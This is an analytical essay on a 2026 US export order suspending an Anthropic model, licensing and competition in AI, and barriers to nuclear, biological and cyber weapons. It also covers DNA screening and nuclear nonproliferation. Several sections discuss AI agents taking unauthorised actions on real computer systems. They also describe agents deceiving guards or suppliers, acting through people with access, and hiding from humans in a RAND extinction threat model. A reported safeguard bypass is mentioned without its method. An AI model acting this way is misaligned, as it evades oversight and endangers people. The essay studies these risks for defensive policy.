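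On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models. The requirement applied anywhere in the world and included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern.

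The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a form of catch-all control that takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter, the power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and the risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown says these grounds had never before been used against every foreign person regardless of country.

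The law firm also doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The Commerce Department said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department the power to regulate remote use, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

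The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger, and Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown a serious way around the safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor, already known, and within reach of other public models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit, including some much weaker ones and China's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result, but if they were accurate, an attacker denied access to Fable lost very little.

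A second letter on 26 June let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign staff and Anthropic's. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic had also agreed to report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The Commerce Department can still reimpose the controls.

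Fortune (2026) reported that organisations in about 15 countries had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their systems, and that Japanese and South Korean organisations were among those that lost access. At the G7 summit a few days later, President Macron of France called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction. AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) says he pleaded with the United States to share its best AI and promised more money for French developers in case it did not. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared reliance on a few AI models to the risks behind the 2008 financial crisis, according to Stan's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* (2026). A United Arab Emirates official told Axios that partners should help design such controls instead of having them imposed (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

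These governments did not break with the United States. In late June, while the restrictions on Fable were still in force, the EU and several of its members joined an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* pointed out that, apart from some cyber defence, most European users could do their work with other models. The order lasted under three weeks, so customers had little time to switch suppliers, even if it alarmed them.

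Graylin and Rosenwasser think the damage to trust will last. They say it was no coincidence that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the day after the shutdown and advertised it as available across all borders. A developer cannot train a model in a day, so the order affected at most the timing and the advertising. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that the Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent among its top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before June, and OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily. The figures show that alternatives to American models exist and are popular, but they do not measure the effect of the order.

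The American government was loosening its chip controls on China at about the same time as it was cutting off its allies. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* reported that Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, called banning Fable while selling China the chips to build its own version "a gift to China". His criticism is fair if the order was meant to protect an American lead. It is less fair if officials only wanted to stop a dangerous product until its maker had repaired it, but then they had little reason to leave it running for Americans.

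### Encryption and satellite navigation

The United States has tried to restrict widely useful software before. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption, which protects messages from eavesdroppers, as a munition. American companies could generally export only versions with short keys, and in 1995 a French student broke one of these in about eight days using idle time on ordinary office and university computers. Programmers abroad could also write strong encryption from published research. The government dismantled most of the controls by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski draw the usual lesson, that export controls work poorly on software that people can copy for almost nothing.

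The encryption controls may deserve slightly more credit. For most of a decade, they kept strong encryption out of many mass-market products sold abroad, which was useful to American intelligence agencies. But they did not prevent anyone who cared enough to look for an alternative from getting strong encryption.

Open-weight AI models can spread in the same way, but running them takes more hardware. Encryption ran on any home computer in 1995. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and even at half a byte each, holding them in memory would take about ten H200 chips. A company or a government department can afford that many, and others can rent them by the hour. Chip controls could therefore limit how widely people use a published model in a country under embargo, although they cannot stop anyone from having a copy. Closed models cannot spread as encryption did unless somebody steals the weights.

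Satellite navigation is a better guide to how allies behave. The American military built GPS and let civilians everywhere use it for free, but until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. Even afterwards, it could deny the service in a crisis. European governments had no quarrel with the United States that made this likely, yet they built their own system, Galileo, which began limited service in 2016. Russia restored its own system and China built another. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars and argue that allies paid because American assurances could never be completely credible.

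Europe built Galileo even though the United States had never switched off GPS for its allies. The United States has now switched off an AI model for its allies, so we would expect strong efforts to build independent AI. This is much harder than building Galileo because of the cost. A satellite system needs a few dozen satellites and occasional replacements, but Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half every year. A country that could just afford to train one today would need a budget 32 times as large in five years at the lower rate, and over 500 times as large at the higher rate. Hardly any middle-sized country can keep up while this growth lasts, though it cannot last forever.

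Most will probably rely on open-weight models instead, and many of the best of these are Chinese. A government can keep running a model it has already downloaded even if US or Chinese policy changes, but it has no guarantee of getting the next one. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing the Peterson Institute, warn that China could stop its companies from publishing model weights, for example if attackers used Chinese models against Chinese interests.

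### Whether licensing and safety rules favour large developers

Restrictions on AI can also raise barriers inside a country. A new developer must meet the same safety rules as an established one, and many of the compliance costs do not depend on a company's size. If compliance costs $5 million a year, it takes 1 per cent of revenue at a company earning $500 million but half at a company earning $10 million. Critics of AI regulation therefore suspect that large developers support safety rules partly because the rules keep competitors out, a charge similar to the one against the owners of uranium enrichment plants.

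The usual reply is that the laws exempt small companies. Most of those aimed at advanced models apply only above a threshold.

| Law | Which developers it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Those with models trained on more than 10^25 operations, in most cases | Assess risks, test models against attack, report incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Those with models trained on more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety information, report serious incidents |
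| China's rules on generative AI | Anyone who offers such a service to the public | Pass a security assessment and register before launch |

Few small companies come near California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Training at that scale costs about $140 million, and reaching the European threshold of 10^25 costs about $14 million, assuming Nvidia H100 chips that run at 40 per cent of their top speed and rent for $2 an hour. A developer that can pay for the larger training run can probably also pay for some safety staff. A start-up that adapts somebody else's model usually stays outside the European rules on systemic risk as well. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it takes on the original developer's duties only if it uses more than about a third as much compute as the original training.

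China requires review before launch, but this has evidently not closed its market to newcomers. Developers had registered more than 700 large models by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, even though the rules have no size threshold and so should be hardest on small developers. The count excludes any developers that gave up, and it doesn't show how burdensome registration was for the others.

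Thresholds defined by compute have the same problem as chip controls. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 2.1 years. A government worried about that capability then has to lower its threshold, which subjects smaller companies to the rules, or let those companies build it outside the rules. Even a fixed threshold covers more developers as chips get cheaper. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the European threshold by mid-2025.

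Informal licensing may favour large developers more than these laws do. To help settle its dispute with the government, Anthropic promised early access to new models, teams dedicated to joint research and a "significant compute allocation" for official testing. In the month before Fable's release, it had already doubled the staff working on the relevant safeguards by moving people from other teams. A company of thirty people could not offer any of this. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that OpenAI, which limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request, said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that people should judge access restrictions partly by whether they concentrate power.

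So far, though, the American government has used this informal power against the largest developers, and their smaller competitors have gained. Rozenshtein wants Congress to replace it with a licensing system that has published standards and a defined procedure. That would protect Anthropic from arbitrary orders, and new developers would know what they have to do. Whether the system favoured large companies would depend on the licensing threshold and on who pays for the tests.

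Open-weight developers would be the hardest to fit into a licensing system. Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours and bring it back with a better filter, but no company can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A licence for open-weight models would have to come before publication, when the government knows least about how people will use them. Small developers often publish their weights because they cannot afford the data centres to serve customers themselves, so a long wait for permission would hurt them more than it would hurt Anthropic or OpenAI.

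## Whether the same barriers stop AI agents acting on their own

Licensing can restrain an AI developer but not an AI agent, so a different barrier would have to stop an agent from acquiring a weapon. A person who seeks a weapon with AI advice can do physical work, has a bank account and has something to lose. An agent seeking one on its own has these only if it can get them through other people. Nearly all the evidence concerns people with AI advisers, because researchers can test that case in trials with volunteers.

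### Four barriers

An entrant needs materials, facilities, skilled staff, and knowledge, including the ability to work out why a step has failed. Where suppliers check their customers, it must also pass for a legitimate buyer. The ratings below are approximate.

| Barrier | What AI changes | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Cyber weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A great deal | Moderate for states | High, but falling | Nearly the whole barrier |
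| Materials | Almost nothing | Very high | Moderate | Almost none |
| Facilities and skilled hands | Something, through advice and automation | Very high | Disputed | Low |
| Customer checks | Little, if suppliers check the goods as well as the buyer | High | Depends on the supplier | Low |

Suppose an amateur has a one in ten chance of getting past each of four barriers, independently of the others. The chance of getting past all four is then 1 in 10,000. If AI raises the chance of getting past the knowledge barrier to nine in ten, the overall chance becomes 9 in 10,000. The other three barriers still keep the risk from any one person low, but a ninefold increase matters if many people try.

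An agent may also be indifferent to punishment. Setting the penalty S to zero in the decision rule lowers the minimum value at which an entrant goes ahead under strict controls from about 253 to about 167, so cost, delay and the chance of failure still provide two-thirds of the barrier. For the cheap autonomous weapon in the earlier example, removing the penalty lowers the threshold under a ban from about 25, the figure for a state, to about 2.5. Rules that work mainly by threatening punishment are therefore the least likely to restrain software, although discovery could still stop an agent because its operators could shut it down.

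### Nuclear weapons and the need for material

Building a nuclear bomb requires physical material such as enriched uranium, not just information. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that making this material takes large plants or gives off detectable emissions, while final assembly can take place in small laboratories. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the material. AI could help a state with design and with running its plants, but the state would still need the plants.

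Lack of knowledge was already a fairly low barrier for capable states, since small teams have developed basic centrifuges in about two years. AI might do more for a state with few experts. Allison and Herzog expect language models to replace some of the missing expertise, though they cite Montgomery's argument that states may struggle to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes. If Hymans is right about bad management, a ruler who ignores his scientists will probably also ignore advice from a language model.

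Allison and Herzog model a race between technologies that help a state hide a weapons programme and those that help others find it. Detection starts ahead, with a score of 50 against 20 for hiding. The table gives the chance that at least one secret programme goes undetected within ten years, assuming that more states try when hiding becomes easier.

| Progress in AI | Doubling time for concealment | With ordinary improvements in detection | With large, early improvements |
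|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 36 months | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive | 25 months | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 7 months | 76% | 59% |

They offer these figures as illustrations rather than forecasts, and the results depend heavily on how high the concealment score can rise. Its ceiling is 120, which represents limits on material, but even the large improvements raise detection only to 82. Concealment therefore eventually exceeds detection in every row unless detection keeps improving. If bomb material is harder to hide than the ceiling of 120 implies, the ceiling should be lower and the risk in the bottom row much smaller. The 76 per cent also falls to 33 per cent if easier hiding does not tempt more states to try.

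### Novices in a laboratory

Biological weapons do not depend on a material as scarce as enriched uranium, so laboratory skill matters more. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop such weapons.

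*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind of help. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that represent the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The models' safety filters were off, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

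Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better at growing cells (69 per cent compared with 55), though chance could explain that difference. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

This is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

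The trial tested knowledge and practical skill but not the other two barriers, because the organisers supplied the materials and working laboratory that a real amateur would have to find.

The models have also improved since. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations for one task, which 12 people in the AI group completed. The original coding implied that 56 had started the practical work with a correct plan, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had, partly because the models had given wrong advice. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore be as high as 41 per cent, instead of 21. They say that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes. But the 29 may have been the most able participants, so better advice would not necessarily have brought the others up to the same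 rate.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that laboratory inexperience is a poor safeguard, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half the novices without AI learned to grow cells. But about 93 per cent of the novices without AI failed to complete the full core sequence, even though everything they needed was in the room.

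An AI agent working alone has different weaknesses from a novice using AI. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, according to Hindustan Times, novices with AI help scored 28 per cent, while recent models working alone scored 55 to 61 per cent. The novices evidently failed to use much of what the models knew. An agent would avoid that problem, but answering questions is only part of running a laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested whether AI agents could choose the next experiment from the records of 20 real research decisions. The best two met about 41 per cent of the criteria for a good choice. This is a company's own small test, and each agent attempted each task only once.

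An agent could also use an automated laboratory. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes how OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to one, where it tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making a protein by about 40 per cent. People still had to keep the laboratory running. As automation improves, much of the barrier will depend on whether laboratory owners check what customers ask for.

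### Who checks an order for DNA

Researchers commonly order DNA from companies that make it to specification. A careful supplier checks each order against a database of dangerous sequences and, if it finds a match, investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that voluntary screening is costly and that a supplier who skips it may win the order. Like members of a nuclear cartel, suppliers can gain by defecting, but most face no government threat if they do.

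The American government's first screening guidance, issued in 2010, was voluntary. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how the Biden administration then made screening a condition of research funding, and how a 2025 executive order reversed this. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the replacement policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026.

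Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and screen orders with software that a federal standards agency has tested. The machines must run only jobs that this software has authorised, apart from limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

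The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals without federal money, so it misses many of the buyers who worry people most. It also leaves out machines already in use, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. The standards agency gets a great deal of work under the policy without guaranteed funding.

A Senate bill from January 2026 would close the largest gap by requiring all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that in June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress for mandatory screening. The letter says that AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from bad actors. The rule would place little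 burden on the AI companies because DNA suppliers would do the screening, but major American suppliers also want a law.

An American law would still leave the problem of foreign suppliers. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says about 34 per cent of the world's suppliers are in China, and recommends that the two governments discuss screening in their AI talks. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks requirements for access to the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty. That might work for large suppliers that want American customers, but not for a small one that sells only in its own country.

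Screening is better suited to stopping AI agents than most weapons controls are, because it checks the sequence in the same way whether the order comes from a professor, a criminal or a piece of software. But the screening software needs updating. In October 2025 researchers reported that some sequences redesigned by AI could evade it in computer tests, although they did not show that the designs were dangerous. The companies had issued fixes before the study appeared.

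### Cyber weapons

A cyber weapon is a program, so an agent that can write one has already overcome nearly all of the barrier to getting one. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have controlled exports of some hacking tools since 2013, but a licence matters only when somebody sells a tool across a border. The United States briefly required licences for AI models themselves in June 2026, but such licences don't restrict open-weight models already in circulation.

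AI agents took unauthorised actions on real computer systems in 2026, and in ChinaTalk's view one such case helped persuade people in Washington that the risks of advanced AI are more than theoretical. The main defences are repairing software flaws and limiting each agent's permissions. Repairs leave a cyber weapon with fewer targets but do not make it harder to acquire. They lower V in the decision rule, and they work as well against a foreign state as against an AI agent.

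### What an AI would have to obtain

In 2025, the American research institute RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate damage to the climate. According to The Sociable, RAND found that AI is currently unlikely to do so on its own. An AI could still cause great devastation if somebody programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions. Michael Vermeer, the report's first author, discusses the findings in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* To cause extinction, an AI would also need to win people's help or hide from them, and to keep running with nobody left to maintain it.

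An agent that could not cause human extinction could still kill millions of people. But the list of requirements is useful for smaller disasters too, because people control most of the items on it.

Vermeer favours smaller nuclear arsenals and better pandemic surveillance, regardless of how one views the risk from AI. The argument for smaller arsenals is that an AI agent unable to make bomb material could use only what already exists. Nine states own about 12,000 warheads, along with enough uranium and plutonium for many more. An intruder might deceive the guards, managers or computers at each store. Emptying a store removes these weak points, whether the intruder is an AI agent, a terrorist group or a state hoping to steal material. More than 30 countries have already given up all their highly enriched uranium.

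Smaller arsenals would hinder new states less than they would hinder AI agents. A state usually makes its own nuclear material, and a cut in American or Russian warheads does not make a centrifuge harder to build. How the cut is made also matters, because halving the number of warheads at every base leaves just as many bases to guard, and dismantled warheads leave plutonium that somebody has to store. Keeping AI out of launch systems probably does more to stop an agent from causing a launch than reducing the number of missiles. Stricter control of nuclear material is more likely to hinder both agents and new states, since neither can build a bomb without that material.

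### Acting through people who already have access

An AI agent does not need to get past a barrier itself if it can work through someone who already has access. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* replies to RAND that an AI in control of a population could order some people to make weapons and use them on the rest. That is true, but it assumes the AI has already taken control. Weapons controls matter before then, while an agent still has to persuade, pay or deceive people one at a time. Each of them might refuse or report it, much as each illicit purchase can expose a smuggler.

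The more immediate problem is an agent inside an organisation that is allowed to buy. A university laboratory that lets an agent order its supplies will pass an identity check, because the check confirms who the customer is but not who decided on the order. The gap is even larger for governments that already have weapons, since export controls do not apply to what a state's own agents do with its arsenal.

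Treaties bind states, so they can reach an AI agent only indirectly. Resolution 1540 obliges governments to have laws against private weapons programmes, and a court can punish whoever runs the agent. That works only if the operator can be identified and is within reach of a court willing to act. It does little about an agent running on stolen computing power, or one whose operator did not know what it was doing.

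Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that RAND researchers recommend several layers of protection against AI-assisted biological weapons: limits on access, screening of ingredients, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. Deterrence will work on people more than on agents. Laboratories could also require a named person to approve every sensitive order, so that an agent would have to get past one more person, but this would achieve very little if that person approved whatever the agent recommended.

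## Whether holders' restraint changes what other states do

Treaties depend on governments' willingness to enforce them, and the linkage claim is that restraint by holders increases that willingness. This is hard to test because governments rarely say why they inspect few ships or refuse to join sanctions, and the reasons they do give may be excuses. Researchers have instead studied which countries seek weapons, how governments vote and what their diplomats agree to.

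### Five ways disarmament could matter

Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, noticed that people on both sides treated the answer as obvious. He tried to list every argument for and against a link, and sorted them under five factors. The table illustrates each side with one example and does not reproduce Knopf's own list.

| Factor | How holders' restraint could help | Why it might not |
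|---|---|---|
| Security | A country that fears a holder has less reason to arm | Many countries fear a neighbour that has no bomb |
| Institutions and bargaining | Members accept stricter inspections in return for disarmament | Members may want the inspections anyway, for their own safety |
| Norms | The bomb looks less like the mark of a great power | A leader who expects an invasion may not care how the bomb looks |
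| Domestic politics | Opponents of a weapons programme can point to the holders' example | The programme's supporters may have jobs and budgets to protect |
| Psychology | Leaders feel less resentment about unequal treatment | Officials may enforce the rules whatever their leaders feel |

Knopf's summary, the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, distinguishes direct linkage, in which a holder's weapons prompt another country to seek its own, from indirect linkage, in which countries that want no weapons stop helping to enforce the rules. Some critics expect the reverse, that disarmament will frighten the holders' allies into arming.

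On security, Knopf finds that the effect of holders' restraint depends on whom a country fears. Members of India's elite often cite China's bomb as a reason for India's, so Chinese disarmament might once have mattered a lot to India. A country worried about a neighbour without nuclear weapons has no such reason to care. In the decision rule, a holder's restraint lowers V for the countries that holder threatens and leaves V unchanged for most others.

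Knopf considers unfairness the most powerful reason to expect holders' restraint to affect other states' cooperation. Holders keep asking other countries to accept new duties, such as the Additional Protocol or limits on enrichment, before they have met their own NPT obligations. He cites research showing that people react strongly to unequal treatment, and he thinks some governments may therefore withhold cooperation even when another country's bomb would harm them. This is plausible, but governments may not react as individuals do. In laboratory bargaining games, a player who gets an insulting offer often turns down free money to punish the other player. A government acts through many officials, such as those in its customs service, and most of them probably never think about Article VI, the NPT's disarmament clause.

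He is less worried about allies. In a separate project on security promises, he found that allies looked at the quality of the relationship, the extent of defence cooperation and whether Washington consulted them, and paid little attention to the size of the American arsenal. A survey of foreign policy elites in sixteen European NATO countries is consistent with this. American threats to abandon allies that spent too little on defence modestly increased support for acquiring nuclear weapons, and unconditional signs of weaker American commitment increased it more. The United States could probably cut its arsenal without pushing allies towards acquiring nuclear weapons, if it kept their trust in other ways.

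Knopf concludes that commitment to disarmament would tend to strengthen support for nonproliferation, though probably only modestly. He reasons partly that some link probably exists because the arguments against one do not hold in every case. That inference establishes very little, since a link that holds for a few countries could be too small to notice, and a reverse link in a few others could cancel it. His survey of the arguments is more useful as a guide to what researchers should measure.

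### Whether the nuclear treaty restrains its members

Indirect linkage matters mainly if the rules that resentful governments neglect were restraining anyone. The NPT looks successful at first sight. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* points out that more than 190 countries have joined, only North Korea has left, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards.

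But countries that never wanted the bomb had every reason to join, since they gave up nothing they valued, gained access to civilian technology and avoided suspicion. Other members may have wanted the bomb and joined reluctantly, under pressure from allies. In others, a government with nuclear ambitions may have inherited membership from a predecessor and found that leaving would reveal its plans. Only the last two groups are evidence that the treaty restrains its members, and both have good reason to pretend they never wanted the bomb.

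Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in a 2016 article, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* Their unit of analysis was one country in one year. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, using this and other variables as proxies for its attitude to nuclear weapons. Then they matched members with similar non-members and compared how often each group sought nuclear weapons.

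CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that the estimated chance of a country pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for countries outside the NPT and 1.14 per cent for members. Of 13 earlier statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu listed, six found that members were less likely to seek or get nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

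Sorting could produce the same gap even if the treaty had no effect. To take an invented example, suppose that keen countries have a 10 per cent chance of seeking a bomb each year and indifferent ones have a 1 per cent chance, whether or not they join. If 63 per cent of non-members but only 1.6 per cent of members are keen, about 6.7 per cent of non-members and 1.1 per cent of members would seek a bomb each year, on average.

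However, sorting could explain Fuhrmann and Lupu's result only if keenness differed this much between countries that they had already matched. That seems unlikely, and their own checks suggest that only a quite large hidden factor could reverse the finding. A smaller one could still account for part of the gap. CSIS also warns that governments conceal weapons programmes, so researchers disagree about when many began and ended. With so few cases, reclassifying one or two can change a result.

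The comparison also depends heavily on the treaty's early decades, because hardly any countries have stayed outside it since the 1990s. The result concerns membership, not disarmament. If holders' promises persuaded some countries to join, those promises helped lower the risk. Yet almost every member stayed after the holders failed to deliver much of what they had promised in 2000 and 2010. Any damage from those broken promises must have been to how hard members work at enforcement, which Fuhrmann and Lupu did not measure.

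### Arsenal size and other countries' choices

Researchers were slow to study how holders' policies affect other states. Gartzke and Kroenig observed that there was a huge literature on why countries want nuclear weapons, but few researchers had examined which policies encourage or slow their spread.

Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, ran the most direct statistical test. He compared the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 with whether other countries explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether they gave sensitive nuclear help to others, and how they voted on nonproliferation in the UN Security Council. He found no evidence that the size of the arsenal was related to any of these. He thinks security, economic and political factors explain these decisions, and that American nuclear policy has little or no influence on them.

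This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the linkage claim, which is that fewer warheads alone make other countries much more cooperative. The American arsenal fell from a peak of about 31,000 warheads in 1967 to about 5,000 by 2011. If the claim were true, a cut of more than 80 per cent should have produced some visible change.

Kroenig's test provides less evidence than a reader might expect from 67 years of data. The American arsenal has only one size in any year, so Kroenig could not compare countries facing a large arsenal with countries facing a small one at the same time. The data essentially contain one long rise and one long fall in the arsenal's size. During the fall, the Soviet Union collapsed, centrifuge designs spread and Iraq's secret programme came to light, and any of these could hide a modest effect of disarmament.

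Kroenig also measured the number of warheads, which many governments say matters little to them. Knopf reports that countries without nuclear weapons give more weight to signs that holders intend to keep theirs forever. A holder can scrap thousands of old warheads and still show every sign of keeping the rest. Countries without nuclear weapons often cite the test-ban treaty as an example. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

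Security Council votes also leave out the most relevant behaviour. They come from fifteen governments, five of which are nuclear-weapon states, while the linkage claim is mostly about the other countries and routine work such as checking exporters. A better test would track licensing, cargo inspections and adoption of the Additional Protocol in many countries, before and after a holder kept or broke a particular promise.

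In 2009, an American commission on nuclear policy reached mixed conclusions that fit this evidence fairly well. Its members included prominent sceptics about disarmament, such as the former defence secretary James Schlesinger. The commission doubted that American cuts would have any good effect on North Korea or Iran, but it thought other countries might not support nonproliferation if the holders took no further agreed steps to rely less on nuclear weapons (Reif 2013).

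### The American policy change of 2010

The Obama administration gave researchers a change in policy to study, rather than a change in the number of weapons. In its Nuclear Posture Review of April 2010, the official statement of what American nuclear weapons are for, the administration promised not to use or threaten to use them against NPT members that met their nonproliferation obligations. Earlier promises had made an exception for a country that attacked alongside a nuclear-armed ally. The new promise held even if a country attacked with chemical or biological weapons, though the United States would judge which countries were meeting their obligations. The review also retired the navy's nuclear cruise missiles.

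Thirteen researchers studied the response in nine countries, in NATO and at the NPT review conference that May. *Reviewing the Nuclear Posture Review* (2011), their introduction, describes four ways the policy might influence other governments. It could make them feel less threatened, change their idea of how a responsible nuclear power behaves, strengthen one side of a domestic argument, or make new bargains possible.

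In *After the Nuclear Posture Review*, Sagan (2011) judged the results a clear success. NATO members such as Germany, Norway and Belgium felt encouraged to press for the removal of American tactical bombs from Europe. Russia had been considering early nuclear use in regional and local wars, but instead limited nuclear use in a conventional war to attacks that threatened the state's existence. At the NPT conference, members agreed on a final document and praised the stricter inspection rules. Harald Müller, a political scientist on the German delegation, reported that this would have been impossible without Obama's embrace of disarmament.

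The Russian example is weaker than Sagan suggests. Russia published its doctrine in February 2010, two months before the American review, so the finished review could not have influenced it. Obama's 2009 speech in Prague or the arms control talks then under way could have. But Russia lowered its threshold for nuclear use in 2024, during its war in Ukraine, so any influence did not last after relations worsened.

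The conference is better evidence, because a participant in the negotiations described how the change in American policy helped. The previous conference, in 2005, had failed, and many countries blamed the Bush administration's attitude to its disarmament obligations. Still, these are only two conferences, and agreeing to a final document is a much smaller concession for a government than accepting an inspection or losing an export sale.

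Ford saw almost no response in nearly the same months, but he concentrated on North Korea, Iran and the countries voting on sanctions, while Sagan gave more attention to allies and to diplomats in New York. Both could be right if restraint wins over governments that already support the rules but has little effect on those breaking them. Some Indian and Chinese observers were also unimpressed, and one Indian commentator called the document "more posture than review".

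### Treaties that forbid the same weapons to everyone

If unequal rules weaken enforcement, treaties that treat all members alike should be better enforced. The chemical and biological weapons conventions do this, so they offer a rough comparison with the NPT.

| | Nuclear (NPT) | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 190 | 193 | About 190 |
| May any member keep the weapon? | Yes, five | No | No |
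| Routine inspections | Yes, in non-nuclear-weapon states | Yes | No |
| Known or alleged violations by members | Secret weapons work in Iraq, Libya, Romania and North Korea | Syrian attacks with sarin and chlorine. Britain also blames Russia for a 2018 nerve-agent attack, which Russia denies | Large Soviet programme, smaller one in South Africa |
| Holders' stocks | About 12,000 warheads, including those of four countries outside the treaty | All declared stocks destroyed by July 2023 | No declared stocks remain |

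Treaties that apply the same rules to every member have not attracted noticeably more members or ended cheating. The Soviet Union was the worst violator of the biological convention, even though it was one of the three governments responsible for administering it. Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013 and, according to international investigators, went on using chemical weapons for years. Other members eventually suspended its voting rights.

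The history of the two negotiations gives the linkage claim more support. During the talks on chemical weapons, the United States wanted to keep 2 per cent of its stock until every country able to make such weapons had joined the treaty. Many governments objected because this would have created two classes of member. President George H. W. Bush dropped the demand in May 1991 and also gave up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons, and negotiators finished the text in September 1992. The end of the Cold War and fear of Iraq's chemical weapons also helped produce the agreement.

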